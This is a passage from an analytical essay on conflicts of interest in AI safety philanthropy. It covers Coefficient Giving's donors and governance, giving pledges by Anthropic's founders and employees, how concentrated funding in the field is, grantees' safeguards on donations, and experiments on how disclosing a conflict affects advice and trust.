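The donors' money goes into a public charity, now called Coefficient Giving Advisors, and Coefficient's staff look for projects and choose the grants. All five people on the original team worked for Open Philanthropy. None of the published descriptions mentions outside donors voting on individual grants, though they may have some influence in private. The donors chose the cause and agreed to support the strategy, and they can decline to give again.

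Coefficient can also work with another organisation without giving up control. In June 2026 the Center for Global Development (2026), a think tank, invited proposals for research on lead. Its panel reviews the applications and helps choose among them, but Coefficient makes the final decisions and issues the grants.

This suits donors who don't want to build their own staff. Anna McKelvey, who joined the lead fund through the Alpha Epsilon Fund, gave that reason in the Associated Press' *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started* (2025): "We don't have to reinvent any wheels."

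A fund like this would reduce the damage to AI safety grantees if a single donor left, but they would still have to please the same grantmakers. Pooling donations could even make the concentration of opinion worse, because a researcher whose views Coefficient's staff found unpersuasive could lose access to a dozen donors' money at once.

Coefficient's tailored lists of grants are more promising in this respect, because donors make the final choices. Berger wrote that his team offers these lists especially in areas where it wants more varied funding. Staff still decide which grants to list, but a donor can reject the staff's favourites and look elsewhere.

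### How much came from other donors, and how much went to AI safety

Coefficient directed more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024. In 2025 it directed more than $200 million from such donors, out of a total of more than $1 billion, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Berger wrote in the letter that total giving had risen by over 50 per cent, which implies a 2024 total of roughly $670 million.

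On these rounded figures, outside donors' share of giving rose from about 15 per cent to 20 per cent, making Coefficient slightly less dependent on Good Ventures. The amount of the couple's money it directed also grew, from about $570 million to $800 million.

Some news reports describe the outside money as commitments. Good Ventures' *In the News* quotes Forbes as reporting "more than $200 million in commitments" from billionaires including Southworth and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Commitments can take years to become grants. The lead fund, for example, planned to spend its money by the end of 2027, and Coefficient Giving's *Lead Exposure Action Fund* reports that the fund has given just over $60 million so far. Adding the fund's $125 million to the $200 million for 2025 could count some of the same money twice.

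Coefficient has not published how much of the money from outside donors went to AI safety. The Associated Press reported that these donors gave more than $300 million over two years, mostly for global health. That leaves less than half for everything else, including AI, farm animals and the $120 million Abundance and Growth Fund, which supports economic growth and scientific progress. A later $140 million pooled fund was for vaccines.

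The AI share is probably small but not zero. Luke Muehlhauser's team had already been recommending right-of-centre AI policy groups to other donors. Coefficient's spending on technical AI safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, but Berger's letter did not break these figures down by donor.

Outside money for global health can also affect AI funding indirectly. If other donors pay for work on lead exposure that Good Ventures would otherwise have funded, Good Ventures can spend more on AI. Coefficient would then have a wider group of donors overall, while its AI grantees would depend on the couple as much as before. There is no evidence that Coefficient planned this, but the overall 20 per cent is a poor measure of how independent its AI work has become.

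### Who controls Coefficient

The main company behind Coefficient, which employs the staff who investigate and recommend grants, kept the same board.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Open Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving |
| Outside donors' share of giving | About 15 per cent in 2024 | About 20 per cent in 2025 |
| Board of the main company | Tuna (chair), Moskovitz, Alexander Berger and Elie Hassenfeld | The same four people |

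Berger is the chief executive. Hassenfeld co-founded GiveWell, which lets Good Ventures and Coefficient fund up to 20 per cent of its operating costs. None of the four represents the new donors or is clearly independent of the couple.

The separate nonprofit that employs Coefficient's researchers replaced one director. Open Philanthropy's 2025 description of its governance listed Divesh Makan, who also sits on Good Ventures' board. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists Rakesh Mehta instead, while Tuna, Moskovitz and Berger remain. The page does not name the directors of Coefficient Giving Advisors, the charity that holds the pooled donations.

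The new page also drops the old one's useful disclosure that Tuna and Moskovitz were the main funders. It refers instead to "a wide range of donors" and lists Good Ventures last among the bodies that award the grants, where the old page listed it first. Each statement is accurate, but a newcomer would learn less from the new page about where most of the money comes from.

In June 2024 Moskovitz wrote that his apparent power came from the lack of other funding sources, "not from structural control", and that new donors could make Open Philanthropy truly independent. He said he would be happy to leave the board, or to enlarge it so his vote counted for less. By April 2026 neither had happened.

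Habryka doubted that new donors would be enough. He thought staff would keep considering Moskovitz's reputation even when advising other donors on grants. He argued that if a new donor arrived with more than about $200 million, some staff should leave and start a separate organisation.

Coefficient has considerable day-to-day freedom. Tuna told Stanford PACS that Berger, the chief executive, decided to change the name. But Berger still answers to the board, and Tuna and her husband, who supply most of the money, make up half of it.

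### Was the new name meant to escape criticism?

Berger told Vox of the change, "There's not a problem that it's trying to solve" (*One of the world's most influential philanthropies is changing its name*, 2025). He said the organisation was returning to its original goal of helping many donors, now that Moskovitz and Tuna were close to giving at the rate they wanted. The record largely supports him, since the lead-exposure fund opened 14 months before the name changed and outside donations were already growing.

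Coefficient also does not hide its past. Its website says it was formerly called Open Philanthropy and links to an explanation. Tuna linked the gift of the Anthropic shares to the criticism, but she did not give the criticism as a reason for the new name.

There are still signs that the organisation was thinking about its reputation. Neither Bajekal's nor Berger's essay mentions effective altruism by name, while the forum post, written for effective altruists, assured them that nothing had changed. Tuna told the Associated Press that most of the organisation's funding partners did not belong to the movement. The press release from Coefficient Giving (2025) highlights saved lives, new housing and better conditions for farm animals but mentions AI only as a tool for designing proteins, whereas Berger's essay lists AI safety among the organisation's main achievements.

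The omissions may simply have been good marketing to donors interested in malaria or housing. But such donors might also have hesitated to join a group they associated with effective altruism or with one controversial couple, so attracting them would have meant improving the organisation's reputation.

Criticism may also have influenced the name change indirectly. Moskovitz was tired of answering for every grant when he wrote in 2024 that he wanted an Open Philanthropy "not synonymous" with his foundation. His retreat from some causes then pushed the organisation to look for other donors sooner, and those donors became the main reason for the new name. So the criticism probably helped bring the change forward, but it does not look like the main cause.

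If the new name was meant to shed old associations, it has had little success. On the day of the announcement, Vox described the organisation as "inescapably associated" with effective altruism. A 2026 column in the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay, *The money is changing. Africa's institutions should be ready for it*, called it "the organisation many of us still think of as open philanthropy". Forum readers mostly complained that the new name was clunky, and some began to call the organisation "CoGi".

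Critics kept making the same connections. InfluenceWatch, a website run by a conservative research group, calls Coefficient "left-of-center" and says that nearly all of its funding comes from Moskovitz and Tuna. The funding claim is out of date for 2025 but close to true for the organisation's whole history. InfluenceWatch also misreads the renaming as a split between Coefficient and an older coalition with Good Ventures, when Coefficient and Good Ventures were planning to work together more.

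The old name led some journalists to think the organisation belonged to OpenAI. Less than a year after the change, Semafor's Ben Smith told Berger that some people now had the impression it was the "Anthropic Foundation".

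## New donors whose money comes from Anthropic

Coefficient Giving looked for other donors partly so that its grantees would depend less on Moskovitz and Tuna. By 2026, many of the most likely new donors to AI safety were founders and employees of Anthropic, in which the couple had invested. Because these donors' wealth came from Anthropic, their money could make the field more dependent on the company even as it became less dependent on the couple.

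### The founders' pledge

In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that all seven of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Fortune (2026) reported that Forbes put each founder's fortune at about $3.7 billion. When Anthropic went public in November, the pledge was worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). If the founders kept the pledge, they would still have an average of about $4 billion each.

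Nothing forces the founders to keep their pledges. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic's filing for the listing calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled the amounts, timing or recipients. Moskovitz could also have gone back on his 2023 promise about his Anthropic returns until he and Tuna gave the shares away. A lockup prevents the founders from selling their shares for up to a year after the listing, though they may be able to sell some after about six months.

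According to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, each founder keeps a say in how the group casts its majority of shareholder votes, as long as he or she keeps at least 2 per cent of the Class A shares held at the listing. A founder could therefore donate 98 per cent of those shares, lose most of the financial interest, and still help run the company that some of the founder's grantees were supposed to watch.

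### Employees, matching and donor-advised funds

About half of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees take part in a programme for donating shares. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer staff. Canelakes reports a TechCrunch estimate that, at $95 a share, employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock and the match would add $53 billion. If Anthropic matches every pledged share in full, those figures imply that employees on the three-for-one terms account for about four-fifths of the combined total, so a fairly small group of early employees would direct most of the money.

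The match also ties more charitable money to Anthropic, because the company pays it in its own stock. An early employee's pledge of $1 million in shares results in $4 million of Anthropic stock for charity.

Many of these shares go into donor-advised funds, and Anthropic works with companies that manage such funds, including Daffy. This commitment is much firmer than the founders' pledge because donors cannot take the shares back. But no law sets a deadline for the money to reach a working charity. Fortune (2026) reported that donor-advised funds pay out only about a quarter of their assets a year.

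The Stanford political theorist Rob Reich called these funds "a scandal" in a July 2026 debate with Alexander Berger, published in Asterisk as *What should we do about all this AI money?* Reich objected that donors get the full tax benefit at once, while the managers earn fees for as long as the money stays in the fund. Berger was less worried, because he thought the average payout was around 20 per cent a year, compared with the 5 per cent typical of private foundations. Reich replied that, despite this average, some accounts pay out nothing for decades.

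For conflicts of interest, secrecy is a bigger problem than delay. Some of Horizon's anonymous donations in 2024 came through Daffy. There is no evidence that those donors worked at Anthropic, but Horizon's tax filings would not have shown it if they did.

In February 2026, before the listing, Anthropic opened a tender offer, an organised sale that let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that buyers were struggling to find willing sellers. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Selling would weaken a donor's conflict of interest, though the donor may still work at Anthropic and own other shares.

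### The Public Benefit Fund and the OpenAI Foundation

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) committed 5 per cent of the company's shares to a new corporate fund, the Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. The listing documents show that Anthropic has since contributed 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November.

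The fund is a company that Anthropic owns outright. This structure lets the fund pay charities or give money directly to groups such as workers who lose their jobs to AI, and it also leaves Anthropic in control. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had not said who would oversee the fund or receive its money. Anthropic has promised more details in the coming months but has announced no timetable for payments.

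Anthropic says nobody will use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, in the United States or abroad. This limit is useful but would not have prevented the arrangements Politico criticised in 2023. Fellowships, think-tank research and tests of AI models can influence policy without counting as lobbying. Anthropic can also still fund political causes with its other money, and has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which it describes as a bipartisan group that promotes safeguards on AI. Transformer reports that the group backs candidates who support AI safety regulation.

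OpenAI has a different arrangement. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 per cent of the company and can appoint its board. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, put the stake at about $130 billion, which implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion. Other estimates are higher because they use a later valuation.

The foundation's conflict of interest is at least as large as that of any Anthropic donor, since it owns a quarter of one company. But anyone who sees its name on a list of funders can guess what it owns. It is harder to guess the financial interests behind an anonymous account at Daffy or the name Coefficient Giving.

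| Commitment | Approximate value | Can the donor back out? | When the money can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion, at the offer price | Yes | Within a year of the listing, for most shares |
| Employees' pledges and the match | $76 billion, at $95 a share | Not once the shares are in a donor-advised fund | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion, on 23 November | Anthropic owns the fund and controls its spending | No timetable yet |

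### How much money may be coming

The best-known estimate of the new wealth comes from Nan Ransohoff, who leads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe. In *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026), Ransohoff called the estimate "napkin math" and set out each assumption.

| Source | Assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26 per cent of a company worth $850 billion | $220 billion |
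| Anthropic's founders | 80 per cent of a 13 per cent stake in a company worth $900 billion | $90 billion |
| Anthropic's employees | An older estimate of $20–40 billion, adjusted for Anthropic's higher value | $60 billion |

Ransohoff assumed that donors would want to spend about 10 per cent of the $370 billion total, or $37 billion, each year. If both companies doubled in value and donors raised their target to 15 per cent, the figure would be around $100 billion a year. Americans give about $600 billion to charity each year.

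The Anthropic part of Ransohoff's May estimate, $150 billion, is already out of date. At the share price on 23 November, the founders' and employees' commitments and the Public Benefit Fund came to about $260 billion. More than half of the increase comes from the fund, which did not exist in May.

The spending rate is much less certain. Reich told the Asterisk audience that even wealthy people have tended to give away only 1 to 1.5 per cent a year. This doesn't directly contradict Ransohoff's figure, which is the rate at which charitable money gets spent. Reich's figure may be the better guide for the founders' $90 billion, which isn't charitable money yet. But he also thought the estimate could be too low, because donors who expect AI to transform the world within ten years have a reason to spend quickly.

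Berger thought a total of roughly $400 billion was reasonable at the valuations of the time and that 10 per cent a year was "not a crazy assumption". He stressed that everything depended on two volatile companies. He expected historically large increases in giving to AI safety, and called the AI side of the new philanthropy "a huge can of worms".

### Is Coefficient the "Anthropic Foundation"?

In September 2026, Berger denied that Coefficient was the "Anthropic Foundation", while Semafor described Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic executives and expected it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main vehicles for the new money. Berger said he had "basically no idea" how large Coefficient would become, because Anthropic's donors were individuals who would make their own choices. In July he had expected donors to defer to existing organisations like his "well under 50 percent" of the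 time.

Anthropic's employees could become very important to Coefficient even if few of them used it. Their pledges and the match were worth about $70 billion on 23 November. If they spent 10 per cent of that each year and sent a tenth of the spending through Coefficient, it would receive $700 million a year. That is nearly as much as the roughly $800 million of Moskovitz and Tuna's money that it directed in 2025.

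The donors' financial interest in Anthropic would matter most for grants to groups that test the company's models or advise governments on regulating it. Coefficient's published conflict-of-interest policy covers its staff, so it doesn't settle whether an Anthropic employee's donation can pay for such a grant. A clear public answer would help Coefficient more than denying the nickname. For instance, Coefficient could spend these donations on preventing malaria or lead poisoning and find other money for AI evaluators.

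Some critics think Anthropic already influences funders. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The refusal alone doesn't prove this, since a funder might also reject the group because it thinks protests don't work or fears losing access to companies and officials. But the refusal is consistent with one Effective Altruism Forum commenter's prediction that donors from the AI industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them".

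Political donations are some evidence that some Anthropic employees care about more than the value of their shares. Transformer found that Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians, including Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047. People who only wanted to protect their shares would have little reason to support Wiener. But Anthropic itself favours some regulation, so the donations don't show that its employees would fund someone who wanted to stop the company.

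The Trump administration's allies have a different complaint, which is about the donors' worldview. After the Public Benefit Fund's announcement, Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, circulated a 2010 blog post in which Amodei judged an adult's death "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's death". Budowich presented the post as an example of the "insane beliefs" behind Anthropic's giving.

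### How concentrated AI safety funding is

In October 2025, an essay on Coefficient Giving's website conceded that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures supplied "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) allows an estimate of that share, but warns that its figures are often best guesses and that it may count some money twice. The row for the Survival and Flourishing Fund is a separate estimate. It starts from the $34 million the fund recommended in 2025, 86 per cent of it for AI, and assumes no change in 2026.

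| Funder | AI safety grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $29 million | About $29 million |

Coefficient supplied about 77 per cent of these five funders' total in 2025 and expects to supply about 58 per cent in 2026. Its share of all funding in the field is somewhat lower, because the table leaves out smaller donors and governments. The field is quite quickly becoming less dependent on one funder.

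It is not clear that the field is becoming less dependent on AI companies. Coefficient's largest donors put their Anthropic shares into an unnamed nonprofit. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was also an early investor in Anthropic. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* names him among those who could profit from the listing, though it is unclear how many shares he still has. Coefficient and Tallinn's fund account for about 60 per cent of the funding expected in 2026. Adding the OpenAI Foundation brings the share from funders with ties to Anthropic or OpenAI to about 74 per cent.

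Longview could raise this share further. If the extra $290 million Longview expects to give in 2026 came entirely from Anthropic employees, funders and donors with ties to Anthropic alone would supply about 76 per cent. That is an upper limit, since Longview also advises donors with no connection to the company.

In 2026 Oliver Habryka, who had criticised Moskovitz's cuts two years earlier, announced a new fund with initial money from Tallinn, Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and others. A grantee could reasonably say the fund has multiple donors, but Tallinn and Moskovitz were both early investors in Anthropic.

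Some of METR's funders, such as the European AI Office, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, did not get their money from AI companies. But Pew and Packard may soon own a little Anthropic stock through index funds, now that anyone can buy it. A sensible rule would therefore exclude tiny holdings and depend on whether a fall in one company's shares would noticeably affect the donor's giving.

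### Fifty donors and one company

Suppose an evaluator has a $10 million budget, all from one foundation that holds 40 per cent of its assets in Anthropic. The evaluator then recruits 49 more donors. The foundation cuts its grant to $4 million, 40 Anthropic employees give $125,000 each from funds that still hold only Anthropic stock, and nine unconnected donors give the remaining $1 million.

| | One donor | Fifty donors |
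|---|---|---|
| Largest donor's share of the budget | 100 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Money tied to Anthropic's share price | $4 million | $6.6 million |
| Loss if the shares halve and every donor cuts in proportion | $2 million | $3.3 million |

The evaluator is safer in one important way, because no single donor can now close it by withdrawing funding. Forty employees are also less likely than one foundation to agree to punish it for a harsh report. But the employees work for the company being tested, hear the same arguments from the same colleagues, and would all have less to give if the share price fell.

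A common way of encouraging new donors could make this worse. Open Philanthropy explained in its October 2025 essay that many top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source such as Good Ventures. A new donor's dollar can therefore "unlock" roughly another dollar from Good Ventures, and Open Philanthropy sometimes offered formal one-for-one matches. If the new donor works at Anthropic, the grantee meets its target for funding diversity, but both dollars come from people whose fortunes have been linked to Anthropic.

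### Safeguards and the cost of refusing

Anthropic has recognised part of the problem. The February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy calls for independent reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on it, wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do the reviews.

Several organisations have adopted or proposed safeguards, but each leaves a gap.

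| Safeguard | Who uses or proposes it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing gifts from employees of leading AI companies | METR and the Tarbell Center | Money that arrives through another funder |
| Limiting any one donor's share of the budget | Many of Open Philanthropy's top grantees | Many donors from the same company |
| Having other people choose the grants | The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which uses part-time recommenders | Donors can still stop giving |
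| Accountability rules for the whole industry | Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher | Companies or governments would have to agree on them |

METR seems to have tightened its rule in 2026. In March it told Transformer that it took no money from AI companies, their executives or "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions", and that in practice it was usually stricter. Its published rule now covers all employees of frontier AI companies. Transformer found that three other AI safety nonprofits, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI, had no published policy on such donations.

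Tarbell, which publishes Transformer, accepts no personal donations from employees of companies that develop frontier AI. But Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, so if those employees give to Coefficient, their money could support Transformer without breaking Tarbell's rule. Transformer handled this fairly well in its own article by disclosing its ties to Coefficient, to Longview and to a donor it quoted, although it added the Longview disclosure only after publication.

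Grantees could close the largest gap by limiting how much of their money comes from people with large holdings in any one company, instead of limiting each donor separately. Donor-advised funds could help by selling Anthropic shares as soon as they are allowed to.

The main objection to strict rules is that the work might not happen. Berger told Semafor that organisations like Redwood Research "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support", and that government AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff. If AI safety groups refused money from Coefficient, Tallinn and the OpenAI Foundation, they would lose roughly three-quarters of what the five funders expect to give in 2026. No other donor is ready to replace $1.3 billion a year, so AI companies would face less outside scrutiny.

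That is a strong argument against refusing all such money, but a weak one against refusing money for the most sensitive work. Only some AI safety groups test a company's models or advise governments on how to regulate it. METR has found enough other support to refuse employees' donations, but it is unusually well known, and a new evaluator would find this harder. Donors whose money comes from Anthropic could still pay for technical research that anyone can check, or for work unconnected to the company.

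Wenar would rather Anthropic's employees spent money on their own industry than on global poverty, because they understand the industry better. They could do that by funding research and leaving the evaluation of Anthropic to others. But a grantee's rule about which donations to accept doesn't help groups that are never offered any. PauseAI wants to halt the AI development that these donors' fortunes depend on, so it would probably struggle to get their money even if every evaluator had perfect safeguards.

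## What the steps achieved: restored credibility or conceded framing

Most of the steps people took in response to conflict-of-interest accusations drew new accusations. The table compares the main cases.

| Who | Charge | Step | Cost | Did it remove the interest? | What critics said afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Its fellows in Congress served their funder's interests | Became a separate nonprofit, found new donors, refused corporate money | Any corporate gifts it turned down | Partly, but most of its later donors are anonymous | The Washington Examiner renewed the charge in 2025 |
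| Jason Matheny | He ran RAND, which advised the government, while a trustee of Anthropic | Left the trust | A say in choosing Anthropic's directors | Yes | Ted Cruz still called him a trustee nine months later |
| Luke Muehlhauser | He led AI policy grantmaking while a director of Anthropic | Left the board | A board vote | Yes, but his employer's main donor still had shares | Some people worried about AI risk said he should have stayed |
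| Dan Hendrycks | He promoted a bill that might have brought his start-up customers | Gave up his shares | Unknown | Yes | Opponents of the bill attacked his donors |
| Epoch AI | It did not tell contributors that OpenAI was paying for a benchmark | Adopted disclosure rules and held back some answers | Little | No, but outsiders could now see it | Some mathematicians wanted tests without company money |
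| METR | It depended on the companies it tested | Refused gifts from their employees | A growing pool of possible donations | Employees' gifts, yes; shareholders' gifts, no | Kevin Bass and others pointed to its donors' shares |
| Moskovitz and Tuna | They could profit from advice they paid for | Gave their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit | About $500 million, by Forbes's estimate, less any tax benefit | Their personal interest, yes; the nonprofit's, no | Bass said their grantees depended on Anthropic's share price |
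| Open Philanthropy | It spoke for one couple | Changed its name and opened funds to other donors | Little | No, since the couple still supplied about 80 per cent of the money | Some people called it the "Anthropic Foundation" |

The table leaves out Good Ventures' decision to drop several causes in 2024, which was made mostly for other reasons and did not affect the Anthropic stake.

Once someone had given up an interest, critics seldom kept complaining about it. Cruz did, but he had his facts wrong. More often, critics turned to the funding behind the person's work. After Hendrycks gave up his shares, for example, they concentrated on who funded his nonprofit, as some had from the start.

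### Two arguments about the steps

This pattern fits two opposite arguments. One is that the steps restored credibility:

1. Listeners discounted the experts' advice because the experts or their donors had a financial interest in it.
2. The steps removed that interest or let listeners see it.
3. Listeners found out about the steps.
4. Listeners therefore had less reason to discount the advice.

The argument works only for people who objected to the money. It is also much stronger for Hendrycks, who got rid of his shares, than for Epoch, which kept OpenAI's funding and disclosed it.

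Those accused of conflicts of interest often failed to publicize the steps they had taken. For most of 2025, few people knew about Moskovitz and Tuna's gift, and the Anthropic page that misled Cruz had no note that Matheny had left, though both problems would have been easy to fix.

The opposing argument is that the steps conceded the critics' main point:

1. The experts said that they feared AI because of the evidence, and that money had not influenced them.
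2. If so, giving up the money would not change their advice.
3. They gave it up anyway, so onlookers concluded that the money had mattered.
4. Once onlookers think money explains one expert's views, they suspect every remaining tie, and critics demand that the next one go too.

Oliver Habryka predicted something similar in 2024, when he warned that Good Ventures' retreat from controversial grants would show critics that pressure worked.

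An expert who is sure of his own honesty may still sell his shares because he knows his listeners can't check it. He can do this without admitting anything. The argument doesn't account for this ordinary reason for giving up an interest, but it is about what onlookers conclude, and they may still take the sale as an admission.

### How judges and doctors handle conflicts

American federal judges must step aside from a case if someone might reasonably question their impartiality, or if they know they have a financial interest in one of the parties, however small. When a judge who owns ten shares in a company passes its case to a colleague, hardly anyone takes this as an admission that the shares would have swayed the ruling.

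The Supreme Court applied the broader rule in *Liljeberg v. Health Services Acquisition Corp.* (1988). A judge had decided a dispute over a hospital while sitting on the board of a university that stood to gain from the result. He said he had forgotten the university's interest. The Court held that he should have stepped aside anyway, because a reasonable observer would have doubted his impartiality, and it did not need to find that he was biased.

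The case is a useful comparison for Moskovitz and Tuna. The judge would not have profited personally, but he helped run a nonprofit that would have. The same doubt applies to the couple if they help run the nonprofit that holds their former shares.

Rules for doctors rely more on disclosure. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a 2014 study of general practitioners, describes several of these rules. Medical journal editors recommend a standard disclosure form for authors, and a US law requires drug companies to report their payments to doctors, which are listed on a public website. Being listed there is not an admission of prescribing the wrong drugs.

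Stepping aside or disclosing an interest does not have to concede bias. But professional rules on recusal and disclosure apply to everyone in the profession before anyone makes an accusation. Hendrycks, by contrast, announced his divestment six days after a hostile article, which made it easier to read as a response to being caught.

The judges' rules also limit which financial interests count. A judge who owns part of a mutual fund usually doesn't have to consider every company in it. AI policy has no accepted limit of this kind, so critics can go from objecting to an expert's shares to objecting to shares held by his employer's donor without seeming to change the standard. METR's ban on gifts from AI company employees is closer to a judge's rule, because METR published it and applies it to every such gift.

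### Disclosure and the quality of advice

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) argued in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. Cain's dissertation describes their experiment, in which 147 students acted as advisers or estimators.

The advisers examined six jars of coins closely and knew each held between $10 and $30. The estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion, and guessed what the coins were worth. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while the rest earned more when the estimator guessed too high. About half of the estimators with a conflicted adviser read a note in bold type explaining how the adviser earned money.

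The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average result | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's own estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers with a hidden conflict exaggerated by about $3 compared with their own estimates, and those with a disclosed conflict by about $7. Estimators who read the disclosure discounted the advice by about $2.50 more, but the advice was $4 higher. The average guess in the disclosed group was almost exactly right, but individual guesses were so scattered that the typical error was larger.

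Cain suggests two reasons why disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers may have felt free to exaggerate once the estimator had been warned, or they may have exaggerated more because they expected the estimator to discount their advice. Disclosure had similar effects on earnings in a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated house prices and kept the same partner throughout.

The group without a conflict is the experiment's closest equivalent to divestment. Its advisers gave advice within a dollar of their own estimates, which is good evidence for removing an interest instead of disclosing it. But these advisers never had a conflict to give up, and nobody had accused them of anything.

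Removing the conflict did not make the estimators more accurate. Everyone tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice happened to bring their estimates closer to the true value. In AI policy, too, if most people underestimated the danger, an adviser with a financial reason to exaggerate it might move them closer to the right answer.

Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias, especially when advisers have a reputation to protect or clients can punish them. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) objects that these experiments made lying too easy to detect. Advisers often knew the correct answer to within a narrow range, so anyone who went outside it was plainly lying. In medicine, Cain and Banker argue, most bias is unintentional, and a conflicted doctor can sincerely believe in the treatment that pays better. *Conflict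 of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure can raise or lower bias, depending on whether advisers think their setting puts clients' interests or their own first.

AI policy is closer to Cain and Banker's description of medicine, because nobody can look up the true probability of a catastrophe to catch an adviser exaggerating. But AI policy experts have reputations that last for years, unlike the students with the coin jars.

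Cain also describes an experiment in which 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States, after seeing a figure that was 50 per cent too high or too low. Some read a warning that the figure came from someone who wanted their answer to be too high or too low. The warnings made no significant difference, and the students' answers still moved towards the figure. If policymakers behave similarly, telling them about a donor's shares after they have heard the advice will not undo much of its influence.

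### Disclosure and trust in the adviser

The coin-jar experiment was about the quality of advice. In *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, Sah and Feiler (2020) ran six experiments with 1,766 people to test how disclosure affects trust when the advice is good.

In the first, 374 adults chose between two lotteries, worth $17 and $13 on average. An adviser always recommended the better one. Half of the participants also read that the adviser would get a $10 bonus if they followed the advice. Of those, 33 per cent wanted a different adviser for their next decision, compared with 14 per cent of the others.

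Disclosure also damaged trust among participants who could see every possible prize and so could check that the advice was good. When they read about the bonus, 13 per cent chose the worse lottery, compared with 4 per cent when they did not. Sah and Feiler think people blame the conflict on the adviser's character, even when the advice is plainly right.

Volunteering the information didn't help. In another experiment, with university students, advisers introduced the bonus with "I would like you to know" instead of "I am required to tell you". Half of the students who read this wanted to change advisers, compared with 27 per cent of those who read nothing about a bonus.

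Two things reduced the damage. When advisers recommended the better lottery, even though the worse one would have earned them the bonus, disclosure made almost no difference. With disclosure, 20 per cent of participants wanted to change advisers, compared with 19 per cent without it. In another experiment with the same kind of advice, some participants also learned that the researchers had assigned the bonus and the adviser had no choice about it. Only 7 per cent of them wanted to change advisers, compared with 18 per cent after an ordinary disclosure.

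Openness alone may not restore trust in funders. Open Philanthropy's candour about its 2017 grant to OpenAI could have given readers a new reason to distrust it. Disclosure was still justified because people were entitled to know, and a hidden conflict may do more damage if an outsider uncovers it.

Moskovitz's call for Anthropic to slow down is somewhat like the advice that cost the adviser a bonus, but critics who see warnings about AI as advertising don't think he is sacrificing anything.

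The experiment in which researchers assigned the bonus also suggests why judges can step aside without looking guilty. Onlookers can attribute the decision to a general rule rather than to the judge's character. AI safety groups could get some of the same benefit by adopting common rules before the next accusation.

According to Medical Xpress (2014), Sah has also suggested that an adviser with "nothing to declare" can use this as a sign of integrity. That supports divestment, but Hendrycks differs from someone who never owned the shares, because onlookers know he once did.

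Sah and Feiler describe the effects they found as small to moderate. Their participants knew almost nothing else about the adviser. A Senate aide who has worked with RAND for years would probably put more weight on that experience than on a paragraph about its donors.

### Doctors' trust in industry-funded trials

Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) tested whether experts judge research by its funding, in a study described in The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*. They gave 269 American specialists in internal medicine summaries of trials of three invented drugs. Each summary named a large drug company as the funder, named the National Institutes of Health, or did not mention funding. The trials also ranged from rigorous to poor, and each doctor read three summaries that together covered all three funding conditions and the full range of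 rigor.

The doctors could tell strong trials from weak ones. But at the same level of rigour, they found the company's trials less credible and were less willing to act on them. This concerned Kesselheim and colleagues, who thought a trial's method, "not its funding disclosure", should mainly determine its credibility, according to Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2012).

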